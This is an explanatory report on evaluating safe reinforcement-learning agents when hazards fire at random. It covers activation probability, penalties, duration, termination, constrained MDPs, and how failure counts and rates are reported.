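# Evaluating safe reinforcement-learning agents when hazards are probabilistic

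## Agents, hazards and failures: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and shifts over time towards actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield concerned with the harm an agent can do or suffer, both while it learns and once it is in use. Much of its evidence comes from simulated worlds containing hazards, which are regions or objects that can harm the agent while it occupies or touches them.

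Some hazards cause harm on every contact, and others only some of the time. Hazards of the second kind are harder to measure because an agent can contact them repeatedly without any harm being recorded.

### The learning loop

At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment (where it is and what is around it) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one sequence of steps from a starting state to a terminal state, and the return is the total reward collected during it. Many methods also apply a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*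 (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual formal frame, the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and γ. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

An agent starts at the left end of a corridor of nine cells. It can step left, step right or stay put, and earns 10 for reaching the right end, which ends the episode. One policy is to always step right. An agent following it reaches the goal on the eighth step, so with γ = 0.9 its discounted return is 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.8. The calculations below leave out discounting, which makes the return 10. The fifth cell holds a trap that fires with probability 0.05 on each step the agent spends there.

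A new agent starts with no information about the trap or the goal. It has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and some of those actions will be dangerous. Exploration happens mainly during training, when the policy keeps changing. In testing, the evaluator freezes the policy and observes how the agent behaves.

### Where chance enters

The trap in the fifth cell fires at random, and this report is mainly about hazards of this kind. *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues, 2021) uses such traps in Four-Room, a navigation task where each step in a trap cell has a 5% chance of causing harm.

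The agent's movement can also be random. Suppose the trap fires on every contact but sits in an alcove beside the corridor, and the floor is slippery enough that the agent slides into the alcove on one pass in twenty. The chance of harm per pass is still 5%, but the dangerous behaviour is now walking close to the trap, and every entry into the alcove produces a recorded harm.

The designer may also randomise the layout, placing a trap that always fires in one episode out of twenty. An agent that walks blindly down the corridor again comes to harm on 5% of its passes. If the agent can see the trap and has a way around it, a good policy reduces that rate to zero. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, took this approach in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks whose layouts change at the start of every episode so that an agent cannot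 succeed by memorising one path.

The failure count would look the same in all three corridors, so an evaluator needs to know where the randomness comes from before interpreting it. The sources of chance can also combine. In a robot-arm task, Gimelfarb and colleagues added random noise to the arm's movements and made certain regions impose negative rewards at random. If the slippery corridor had a trap that fired on only 5% of contacts, the chance of harm per pass would fall to 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400.

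### Exposure, activation and failure

Events in the original corridor are described as exposures, activations and failures. An exposure is one time step that the agent spends in the hazard, whether or not harm follows. An activation is the random event in which the hazard causes harm during an exposure. A failure is an activation that harms the agent. In the original corridor, every activation is also a failure. If the agent carried a parcel and the trap sometimes destroyed the parcel without harming the agent, those activations would not be failures.

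Two agents can take the same route to the same goal but face different risks. An agent that walks straight through is exposed to the hazard in the fifth cell once per crossing, with a 5% chance of activating it. An agent that stays in that cell for three steps is exposed three times, so its chance of at least one activation is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

If the first agent crosses ten times and each exposure is independent, the chance that nothing happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That chance is still 36% after twenty crossings and does not drop below 5% until the fifty-ninth. Ten clean crossings are also poor evidence of how often the trap fires, because they would occur 90% of the time if it fired on 1% of exposures and 35% of the time if it fired on 10%. An agent that never enters the trap has the same clean record as one that has entered it ten times and been lucky, but their exposure counts,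 zero and ten, distinguish them.

The agent faces the same difficulty as the evaluator. After crossing ten times without harm, it has no evidence from its own rewards that the fifth cell differs from the fourth. Gimelfarb and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on expected return alone, because it may underrepresent rare catastrophic outcomes.

### Risk-neutral and risk-averse choice

In a version of the corridor with a side passage, the agent can avoid the trap, but the extra walking reduces its return by 1. Each time the trap activates, the agent receives a penalty of 10 and then walks on. The side passage always returns 9. The trap route returns 10 on 95% of crossings and 0 on the rest, for an average of 9.5. A risk-neutral agent maximizes the average return, so it takes the trap route, which is the optimal policy under these rewards.

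A risk-averse agent gives up some average return to avoid bad or variable outcomes. Gimelfarb and colleagues formalise this with the entropic utility of the return R,

$$U_\beta[R] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[R],$$

where a negative β means risk-averse, a positive β risk-seeking, and β close to zero risk-neutral. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) uses the same objective. With β = −0.1 the trap route scores 9.18 against the side passage's 9, so even this mildly risk-averse agent still walks through the trap. With β = −0.2 the score drops to 8.61 and the agent goes around. "Risk-averse" is thus a matter of degree, and the label alone does not reveal which route an agent will take.

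The approximation on the right also needs care, because mean and variance describe a return least well when losses are rare and large. The trap route has a variance of 4.75, so its approximate score at β = −0.2 is 9.03, and an agent that relied on the approximation would choose that route after all.

Another drawback of variance as a measure of danger is that it treats good luck like bad luck. A 5% chance of winning 10 has the same variance as a 5% chance of losing 10. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added objects to Four-Room that paid a positive reward with probability 5%, and the variance-averse agent avoided them.

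Still, risk aversion can work as intended. In the original Four-Room, Gimelfarb and colleagues ran agents through 128 task instances with changing object rewards. Their risk-averse learner collected less reward than the risk-neutral one, but its failures fell gradually from task to task, while the risk-neutral learner's failures rose slightly.

### A penalty in the reward, or a budget beside it

In the two-route example the harm sits inside the reward, as a deduction of 10. A constrained Markov decision process keeps harm and reward apart. It adds a cost signal C and a budget d, and asks for the policy that solves

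$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d.$$

The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the difference between the penalty and constrained approaches with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Under the penalty approach, the designer sets the fine and finds out later how many collisions result. The constrained approach has the designer set an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

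In the corridor, suppose each failure has a cost of 1 and the budget is an expected cost of 0.02 per episode. The trap route gives a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 0.05, which is over budget. The side passage gives a reward of 9 at no cost. The best policy within the budget takes the trap route in 40% of episodes and the side passage in the rest, for an average reward of 9.4 and an expected cost of 0.02. Kushwaha and colleagues note that optimal policies in constrained problems can need this kind of randomisation.

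No fixed penalty makes that policy uniquely optimal. With a penalty c per activation, the trap route is worth 10 − 0.05c, so the agent always takes it when c is below 20 and never takes it when c is above 20. At exactly 20 the routes tie, and the reward doesn't favour a 40% mixture over any other. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a stronger result for a small non-convex problem, in which every penalty coefficient yields a solution that either breaks the limit or stays further within it than necessary and performs much worse. They also report that a bisection search over penalties needed seven full training runs to bring a neural network to a target of 50% sparsity, whereas a constrained method can do it in one.

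The Lagrangian approach, a common constrained method, raises the penalty when the expected cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the expected cost is below the budget. In the corridor, the penalty rises while the agent uses the trap route (0.03 over budget) and falls while it uses the side passage (0.02 under), so it ends up hovering around 20. The rises and falls balance when the agent takes the trap route in 40% of its episodes. In Feng and colleagues' Four-Room tests, an estimated multiplier led to fewer failures than ignoring the cost or adding it to the reward at a fixed weight of 1.

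Ray and colleagues raise the separate objection that even if a fixed penalty produces a safe policy by the end of training, it doesn't guarantee safety during training. Some methods avoid some of the problems with fixed penalties by penalising only the part of the cost that exceeds the budget. But *CSPO* (2026) warns that such methods often need large or problem-specific coefficients, which can make agents overly cautious.

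Ramirez and colleagues do accept penalties where safety is one preference among several rather than a fixed requirement, and they concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve. A budget on expected cost is also a weaker guarantee than it may sound, since the optimal policy above stays within its budget and still sends the agent into the trap in four episodes out of ten. A designer can be stricter by forbidding any cost above a limit at every step, or by constraining the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a specified worst fraction of outcomes. Anyone reading a published budget also has to know whether it counts failures or exposures, because a budget of 0.02 failures per episode permits 0.4 exposures when the trap fires 5% of the time.

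### How often researchers study rare hazards

A trap that fires on 5% of exposures is unusual in this literature. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) mapped 72 papers published between January 2017 and August 2022 and identified 178 "risk factors", their term for features of an environment that an agent should avoid or mitigate. They sorted these by frequency, meaning the probability that the bad outcome follows, averaged over the situations and actions that can lead to it.

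| Frequency | Probability | Risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 100% | 112 |
| Common | 50% to under 100% | 15 |
| Sporadic | 25% to under 50% | 3 |
| Uncommon | 10% to under 25% | 9 |
| Rare | 1% to under 10% | 4 |
| Very rare | under 1% | 0 |
| Not classifiable | – | 35 |

Of the 143 risk factors with a known frequency, 127 were certain to occur or had at least an even chance of occurring. The corridor trap belongs in the rare band, which contains four risk factors from three papers.

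The "guaranteed" row includes both hazards that always do harm and some outcomes that are certain to be random, such as price changes in a trading simulation. The mapping counts 88 risk factors that involve randomness, and at least 22 of them must be in the "guaranteed" row even if every entry in the other rows involves randomness. A risk's band also depends on how the risk is described. The corridor trap is rare if the bad outcome is an activation, but guaranteed if the bad outcome is entry into the fifth cell, because stepping right from the fourth cell always leads there. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues acknowledge this dependence.

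Their sample also has gaps. The Four-Room study by Gimelfarb and colleagues was published within the period but is not among the 72 papers, perhaps because the search terms were "safe", "risk-sensitive" and "risk management", while the study uses the term "risk-aware". The true share of rare hazards may be somewhat higher than the table suggests, though it would take many such omissions to change the overall pattern.

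The 2023 count, which stops at August 2022, remains the relevant one because none of the three later surveys is organised by how likely a hazard is to occur. Kushwaha and colleagues organise theirs by type of constraint and by algorithm. They describe a 2024 review by Wachi and colleagues as a comparison of ways to formulate safety constraints, and another by Gu and colleagues as an overview of methods, theory and applications.

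## Setting the risk: probability, penalty, duration and termination

Few standard tasks include rare hazards, so an evaluator who wants one usually has to add it to an existing environment and set its parameters. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) puts a risky circle in the path of a simulated robot. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attaches random penalties to hazard zones in Safety Gym. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) attaches them to selected cells of a grid.

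The risk configuration is the combination of a hazard's probability, penalty, duration and termination rule. In the two-route corridor, the trap fires with probability 0.05, gives a penalty of 10, occupies one cell of the direct route and lets the agent continue afterwards. Changing any one of these can change which route is best.

### Probability and penalty

With activation probability p and penalty c, one exposure reduces the return by c × p on average. In the corridor this reduction is 0.5, so the trap route has an expected return of 9.5, compared with 9 for the side passage. A risk-neutral agent responds only to this product, so it would treat a trap that fires half the time with a penalty of 1, or one that fires 1% of the time with a penalty of 50, the same as the original.

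A risk-averse agent switches from the trap route to the side passage when the penalty becomes rarer, even if the average penalty stays the same. Under the entropic utility with β = −0.2, the trap route scores 9.48 when p is 0.5 and c is 1, so the agent takes it. The same route scores 8.61 in the original version and −17.0 when p is 0.01 and c is 50.

Those scores are for an agent that already knows the odds. An agent that has to learn them needs 1/p exposures on average to see its first activation, which is 2 for the most frequent of these traps, 20 for the original and 100 for the rarest. The rarest trap, which a risk-averse agent has most reason to avoid, therefore takes the longest to discover.

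An experiment that varies the probability p while holding the penalty c fixed changes both how often the hazard fires and the average penalty. Somavaji NS and colleagues did this with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that risked a penalty of 50 on every step above a speed limit. They raised p from 0.03 to 0.05 and then to 0.1, so the average penalty for a step above the limit rose from 1.5 to 2.5 and then to 5. Their own agent spent 6.4%, 2.9% and 1.1% of its steps above the limit, and a competing agent spent 30%, 41% and 14%. Their own agent's results suggest that agents avoid a hazard more as it fires more often, but the higher average penalty would have the same effect, and each figure comes from only a few trained agents. Lowering c as p rises, for example from 83 at p = 0.03 to 25 at p = 0.1, would separate the two effects by keeping the average penalty at about 2.5.

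The size of the penalty can also be random. In a further test, Somavaji NS and colleagues penalized every step above the limit by a random amount, the absolute value of a Gaussian draw. Because every such step is penalized, the agent gets evidence of the hazard from the first one.

### Duration and the simulator's clock

The chance that one exposure passes without an activation is 1 − p. If exposures are independent, the chance that k of them all pass is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one activation is

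$$P(\text{at least one activation in } k \text{ exposures}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a hazard activates with probability p = 0.05 on each exposure, the chance of at least one activation is 5% for one exposure, 14.3% for three and 40.1% for ten. The average number of activations over k exposures is kp, or 0.5 for ten. This is higher than the chance of at least one activation because some runs of ten exposures contain two or more.

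A larger hazard increases k. Stretching the corridor trap from one cell to three raises the risk of a crossing from 5% to 14.3%, with p unchanged. Speed also affects k, since an agent that covers two cells per step halves its exposures.

So does the length of a time step, which the designer of a simulator often chooses for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the designer halves it to make the physics smoother. An agent that used to spend one step in the trap now spends two, and if p stays at 0.05 the risk of a crossing rises to 9.75%. A stay of ten old steps becomes twenty new ones, and its risk rises from 40.1% to 64.2%. To keep the old risk, the new probability p′ has to satisfy (1 − p′)² = 1 − p, which gives

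$$p' = 1-(1-p)^{1/2}.$$

When a time step is split in two, each half needs a hazard probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/2) to keep the probability over the original step at p. For p = 0.05, this is 0.0253. For a step split into m parts, the exponent is 1/m. Halving p gives 0.025, which is close enough for rare hazards but not for frequent ones. At p = 0.5, halving gives 0.25, but the correct value is 0.293.

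When an episode continues after an activation, the rescaling preserves the chance of at least one activation but raises the average number, because two can now occur per old step instead of one. At p = 0.05, the average rises from 0.05 to 0.0506 per old step, and reducing the penalty from 10 to 9.87 restores the original average penalty. At p = 0.5, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.586, which is too large an increase to ignore. Per-step rewards, the discount factor and the limit on episode length also need rescaling.

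### Independence between steps

The compounding formula fails if activations within an episode are not independent. For example, a trap might fire on every exposure in 5% of episodes and never fire in the rest. Ten exposures would still produce 0.5 activations on average, but the chance of at least one would be 5% instead of 40.1%, and each affected episode would contain ten. An agent with memory could also exploit this trap, because one exposure without an activation shows that the trap is off for the rest of the episode and that staying there is safe.

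Most formal treatments rule out such links. *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) assumes that the environment draws the reward for each state and action independently in every round, and Gimelfarb and colleagues make the traps in Four-Room fire independently at each step. Kastner and colleagues' grid has a looser link. The agent slips on 20% of its moves, and a slip from a risky cell triggers the penalty and sends the agent in a random direction, possibly into another risky cell. Because one activation can lead to further exposures, a calculation based on the planned route will understate the risk.

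### Termination

When the trap activates, the corridor agent receives a penalty of 10 and walks on to collect its reward. If the activation ended the episode instead, the agent would also lose the reward of 10. The trap route would then be worth 9.5 − 0.05c, where c is the penalty, and a risk-neutral agent would stop using it at a penalty of 10 rather than 20. At a penalty of 15, the agent would therefore take the trap route if the episode continued after an activation, but not if it ended.

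In Four-Room, an activation carries a penalty of 2 and ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, an agent with only the goal reward of 1 left to collect loses 3 in total, and an agent that also has valuable objects left to collect loses more. The penalty understates the harm whenever the remaining reward is positive.

When the remaining reward is negative, an agent can benefit from triggering a hazard that ends the episode. In Risky Ant, Ma and colleagues' second task, a four-legged robot's reward at each step is minus its distance to the goal, plus a small bonus for speed. Ignoring the bonus, a robot 10 units away loses 50 in five steps. If a hazard activation carried a penalty of 50 and also ended the episode, a robot far from the goal would gain by standing in the hazard until it activated. The actual task doesn't create this incentive because the episode continues after an activation.

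Termination also limits an episode to one failure. An agent that tries to spend ten steps in a trap with p = 0.05 averages 0.40 failures if the first failure ends the episode and 0.50 if it doesn't.

### Place and visibility

A hazard affects behaviour only if it lies somewhere the agent has reason to go. Somavaji NS and colleagues tested two arrangements in Safety Gym. In the first, one large circular hazard lay across the straight line from the start to the goal, so crossing it was a shortcut. In the second, several smaller circles lay close to the goal, so the agent had to steer between them with less room to manoeuvre.

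Placing a hazard on top of the reward makes the agent choose between safety and the full reward. In Reacher, a robot-arm task by Gimelfarb and colleagues, the hazards are circles centred on some of the targets, so the arm can fully reach those targets only by staying inside the circles. The risk-averse arms hovered at the edge, where they can be pushed inside by random noise in their movements or by the random actions that the test policy takes 3% of the time. Some failures may therefore come from cautious agents working close to a boundary, and a less capable agent that never finds the target can look safer.

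How an agent learns to avoid a hazard depends on what it can observe. The Four-Room agent observes its own position and which objects it has collected. Its observations don't show where the traps are, but the traps stay in the same cells, so it can learn which positions are bad. It receives a signal when a failure occurs, but not after a harmless exposure. In Ma and colleagues' Risky PointMass, the agent is a simple moving point that observes only its own position and the goal's. The hazard in this task doesn't move either.

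An agent that can see hazards can also apply what it learned at one hazard to another it has never touched. If the designer hides the hazards and moves them between episodes, no policy can steer around them, and differences in failures between agents reflect luck or how far each agent travels.

### Published settings

The table sets out the configurations, with the average cost per exposure worked out where the published numbers allow it.

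| Source | Environment | p | Penalty c | c × p | Hazard | After an activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gimelfarb and colleagues | Four-Room | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1, plus lost later reward | fixed cells in a 13 × 13 grid | episode ends |
| Gimelfarb and colleagues | Reacher | 0.035 | 3 | 0.105 | circles of radius 0.06 around 6 of 12 targets | continues |
| Ma and colleagues | Risky PointMass | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | circle of radius 0.3 in a unit square | continues |
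| Ma and colleagues | Risky Ant | 0.1 or 0.05 | 50 or 90 | 5 or 4.5 | circle of radius 3 | continues |
| Somavaji NS and colleagues | Safety Gym, first layout | 0.05 | not stated | – | one large circle on the direct path | continues |
| Somavaji NS and colleagues | Safety Gym, second layout | 0.03 | not stated | – | several small circles near the goal | continues |
| Somavaji NS and colleagues | HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d | 0.05 | 50, 50, 30 | 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 | speed above 2.5; body angle above 0.03; body angle above 0.2 | continues |
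| Kastner and colleagues | Four-rooms grid | tied to a 20% slip | "large", not stated | average reward slightly above 0 | selected cells | continues |

The penalties are not comparable across environments, because each environment has its own reward scale. In Four-Room, for example, a penalty of 2 is twice the reward for reaching the goal.

The Risky Ant row has two values because Ma and colleagues give both when describing the task. The expected penalty is similar in the two settings, but the second setting's penalty is rarer and larger, so a risk-averse agent would rate it differently. The missing penalty sizes in the Safety Gym rows are a bigger problem. Somavaji NS and colleagues report that competing agents often entered the circles and attribute this to the rarity of the penalties. Without the penalty sizes, a reader cannot work out whether entering the circles was worthwhile on average.

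### The break-even condition

Reacher is the only task in the table whose designers published how they calculated the numbers. At each step the arm receives a reward of 1 − 4δ, where δ is the distance from its tip to the target. Inside a hazard of radius δ_f, the average reward falls to 1 − 4δ − c × p.

The best the arm can do outside is to wait at the edge, where it earns just under 1 − 4δ_f. The best it can do inside is to sit on the target, where it earns 1 − c × p on average. A risk-neutral agent therefore prefers to enter if

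$$c\,p \le 4\,\delta_f.$$

With the published values, the left side is 3 × 0.035 = 0.105 and the right side is 4 × 0.06 = 0.24, so the arm can earn more by entering. It averages 0.895 per step on the target and 0.76 at the edge. If it enters but stays more than about 0.034 from the target, it takes the full risk and earns less than it would by waiting outside.

Gimelfarb and colleagues set the task up this way to control the trade-off between risk and reward. A risk-neutral agent should enter, and a sufficiently risk-averse one should not. Assuming independent steps and no discounting, staying outside has the higher entropic utility when β is below about −0.53. An agent with β = −0.3 is risk-averse but should still enter.

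The condition is an approximation. Gimelfarb and colleagues note that it ignores discounting, the limited length of episodes and the other hazards the arm may have to pass on its way. The margin between 0.105 and 0.24 leaves some room for these factors. With c fixed at 3, p could rise to 0.08 before entering stopped being worthwhile.

If crossing a hazard brings g more reward than the safe route, before penalties, and involves k exposures, a risk-neutral agent crosses when the expected total penalty, k × c × p, is less than g. The direct route in Risky PointMass does not meet this condition. The agent moves at most 0.1 along each axis per step, and each step reduces its reward by its distance to the goal plus 0.1. From the far corner at (0.9, 0.9), the straight route to the goal at (0.1, 0.1) takes eight steps, five of them inside the circle. A route around the circle takes twelve steps and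 loses about 3.3 more reward. The five exposures bring an average total penalty of 25, so the penalty would have to fall from 50 to below about 6.6 for a risk-neutral agent to prefer the direct route.

Ma and colleagues wrote that a risk-neutral agent may pass through the circle in Risky PointMass, and their agents trained to maximise average return did so. By this arithmetic, entering the circle lowers the average return those agents were trained to maximise. The published results are consistent with this, since the version trained on the worst 10% of outcomes also had the better mean return, −6.05 against −8.60. Entering the circle is therefore evidence of poor learning more than of a preference for risk.

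Kastner and colleagues built the break-even condition into the cells. A risky cell gives a small positive reward if the agent moves as intended and a large negative one if it slips, so that the average reward is slightly above zero. For instance, a reward of 1 and a loss of 3.9 average 0.02 when slips occur 20% of the time. The average must also be small enough that the agent still prefers to reach the goal, which has a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that circled among these cells forever would collect a discounted total of 0.4. If the average were 0.1, the total would be 2, and the risk-neutral agent would never leave.

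### Hazards that fail to separate agents

A hazard can be badly set in either direction. In the two-route corridor the side passage is always worth 9, and the value of the trap route depends on the penalty:

| Penalty | Trap route, risk-neutral | Trap route, β = −0.2 | Who enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.95 | 9.94 | both |
| 10 | 9.5 | 8.61 | only the risk-neutral agent |
| 30 | 8.5 | −5.25 | neither |

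With a penalty of 1, the worst result on the trap route is 9, the same as the side passage, so no degree of risk aversion would make an agent turn aside. With a penalty of 30 the side passage wins on average too. An evaluator who used either setting would find no difference between the two agents and might conclude that risk aversion had no effect. For a single exposure the useful range is

$$c\,p < g < c,$$

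where g is the extra reward on the risky route. In the corridor g is 1, so the penalty has to lie between 1 and 20. Being inside the range makes separation possible but doesn't guarantee it for a particular pair of agents: at a penalty of 10, the agent with β = −0.1 still enters.

In tasks with changing rewards, g changes too. Four-Room draws a new value between −1 and 1 for each class of object in every new task. When the objects near the traps have negative values, neither kind of agent has a reason to go there, so traps that distinguish the agents in one task can be irrelevant in the next.

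A short pilot run can catch a bad setting before the main experiment. The evaluator trains a risk-neutral agent and a strongly risk-averse one on a few random seeds, then records exposures per episode instead of failures, because exposures are far more numerous. The setting is usable if the risk-neutral agent enters the hazard regularly and the risk-averse agent rarely does. Even the risk-averse agent will enter sometimes by accident, because of random exploration. Four-Room agents, for example, take a random action on 12% of training steps.

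If both agents enter the hazard, the penalty may be too small, or they may not have received it yet. Evaluators can tell which from the activation log. After 100 exposures, the chance that an agent has seen no activation is 0.6% at p = 0.05 but 61% at p = 0.005, so at the lower probability the pilot has to run longer before evaluators can use it to judge the penalty.

If neither agent enters the hazard, the evaluator can switch off the penalty and retrain the risk-neutral agent. If that agent then takes the risky route, the penalty was too high. If it still stays away, either the hazard is off its path or the risky route brings no extra reward, and the evaluator has to move the hazard or change the reward behind it.

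When the environment is simple enough, a check with scripted routes takes less work. With the penalty off, the evaluator drives the agent once along the risky route and once along the safe one to measure g and k, then uses those values to choose c and p. The evaluator should settle c and p before running any of the methods under comparison, because someone who keeps adjusting the hazard afterwards can find a setting that favours almost any method.

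## Counting failures during training and after it

After fixing the risk configuration, an evaluator decides what to count. If a trap fires on 5% of exposures, the evaluator can count at least four things: exposures, activations, episodes with at least one activation, and episodes over a cost budget.

### Four counts from one log

In this invented log, an agent runs five episodes in the corridor and keeps walking each time the trap activates. It crosses the trap cell directly in episodes 1 and 3, lingers there in episodes 2 and 4, and takes the side passage in episode 5. The budget allows five exposures per episode.

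| Episode | Steps | Exposures | Activations | At least one activation | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | 27 | 20 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 4 | 17 | 10 | 0 | no | yes |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Total | 70 | 32 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The exposure count measures how much risk the agent takes. Multiplying it by the activation probability p gives the expected number of activations, which is 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 here, although the trap fired three times. If the evaluator knows p, the expected number is a less noisy estimate of the harm this behaviour causes than the observed count. It remains valid when an activation ends the episode, because each exposure that occurs still has the same chance of harm.

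The activation count measures the harm that occurred. It suits damage that adds up, such as repair bills, but it depends on luck. Episode 4 was safer than episode 3 by this measure, although the agent spent ten times as long in the trap in episode 4.

The number of episodes with at least one activation shows how often the agent gets through a whole task unharmed. If the first activation would destroy the robot, this is the count that matters. Episodes 2 and 3 count the same under this measure.

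The number of episodes over budget depends on whether the budget limits exposures or activations. Episodes 2 and 4 exceed a budget of five exposures, but only episode 2 exceeds a budget of one activation. Neither count tests the constraint in a constrained Markov decision process, which applies to the expected cost. The five episodes average 6.4 exposures, so on this evidence the policy breaks a constraint of five, even though three of the episodes stay within it.

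### What papers call a failure

Papers use "failure" and "violation" for all of these counts and for some others. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) gives each state a cost between 0 and 1 and counts a failure only when the cost reaches 1, for instance when a robot arm topples the block it is pushing. It classes states with a cost above 0.5 but below 1 as dangerous, and treats them as warnings rather than failures. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a failure is a fall that ends the episode. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts an entire episode as a violation if it contains any positive safety penalty. *E2CFD* (2024) reports a "hazardous area exposure rate", which measures exposures relative to the number of episodes.

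The definition of a failure can change within one paper. In the main Four-Room experiments by Feng and colleagues, every step in a trap has a fixed cost of 0.1, equal to the average cost of the original random traps. Each of these steps, or exposures, counts as a failure. In a supplementary experiment, the random traps return and only activations count. The axis for accumulated failures extends to 150,000 in the main experiments and 6,000 in the supplementary one. Most of this roughly 25-fold drop comes from counting only about one exposure in twenty, so the totals don't show that random traps made the agents 25 times safer.

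### Choosing the denominator

An evaluator can turn a count into a rate by dividing it by steps, episodes or reward. In the log, the rate is 43 activations per 1,000 steps, or 0.6 per episode.

Rates per step are common for training, where episodes can vary in length. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) uses a measure from Ray and colleagues called cost regret,

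$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t,$$

where c_t is the cost at step t and T is the total number of training steps. An agent can lower this figure by wasting time. A direct crossing of the corridor takes eight steps and brings 0.05 activations on average, or 6.25 per 1,000 steps. An agent that first waits eight steps at the start has half that rate and the same 5% risk per crossing.

Ending episodes at failure also distorts the count. If training has a fixed number of steps, an agent that fails early goes through more episodes and so has more chances to fail. Suppose that an episode lasts 200 steps unless a failure ends it, and that two agents each train for 54,600 steps. One fails in 40% of its episodes, always at step 50. The other fails in 50%, always at step 190. The first would be expected to fail about 156 times in 390 episodes, and the second about 140 times in 280, so the agent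 with the lower failure rate per episode has the higher count.

| | Fails early | Fails late |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a failure | 40% | 50% |
| Average episode length | 140 steps | 195 steps |
| Episodes run | 390 | 280 |
| Failures | 156 | 140 |
| Failures per 1,000 steps | 2.86 | 2.56 |
| Episodes completed | 234 | 140 |
| Failures per completed episode | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The late-failing agent has fewer failures in total and per step, but the early-failing agent has fewer per episode, and also fewer per unit of reward if each completed episode gives a reward of 1. On a graph of cumulative failures, which agent's curve is higher would therefore depend on whether the horizontal axis shows steps or episodes.

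A failure rate per unit of reward relates harm to useful work. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports costs per 1,000 steps and uses a reward-to-cost ratio when one method has both more reward and more cost than another. The ratio is undefined for an agent that incurs no cost, and it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 100 with ten failures and another earns 20 with one failure. The second has the better ratio, at 20 per failure against 10. If a new energy penalty subtracts 15 from each agent's reward, the first has the better ratio, at 8.5 against 5, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

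The choice between reporting failures per episode and failures per step should depend on the intended use. A delivery robot makes separate trips, so its owner needs the risk per trip. For a machine that runs continuously, failures per hour are more useful, and these correspond to failures per step. Papers that publish the total failures, steps, episodes and reward let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

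### Reading a cumulative failure curve

A cumulative failure curve counts all failures since the start of training, so it never falls. Its slope is the current failure rate. A straight line means that the agent fails as often as before. A flattening curve usually means that the agent is learning to avoid the hazard, but it could also mean that the agent has stopped moving, which would show up in the reward curve.

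Some papers plot the failure rate directly. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) shows violations per episode for an agent balancing a pole on a cart, and by episode 150 the agent consistently chose safe actions. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the curve as the point in training by which 90% of all violations had occurred. At a constant failure rate, that point would come 90% of the way through training, so an earlier one indicates improvement. The paper also reports the total number of violations, which is necessary because an agent with ten violations can reach its 90% point at the same time as one with 1,000.

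The height of the curve is harder to interpret than its slope. Suppose agent A fails 500 times in its first 20,000 steps and then once per 1,000 steps. Agent B doesn't learn and fails four times per 1,000 steps throughout.

| Training steps | Agent A, total failures | Agent B, total failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 500 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 580 | 400 |
| 160,000 | 640 | 640 |
| 300,000 | 780 | 1,200 |

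If training stops at 100,000 steps, B has the lower total, but its finished policy fails four times as often as A's. If training runs to 300,000 steps, A has both the lower total and the lower failure rate. The total adds the failures during learning to the current failure rate multiplied by the time spent at that rate, so which agent has the lower total can depend on how long training runs.

Even when two agents end up equally safe, an early gap in their total failures never closes. If agent C fails 100 times in its first 20,000 steps and then, like A, once per 1,000 steps, A will have 400 more failures than C from then on. The relative gap shrinks, from 3.2 times as many failures for A as for C at 100,000 steps to 1.4 times as many at a million.

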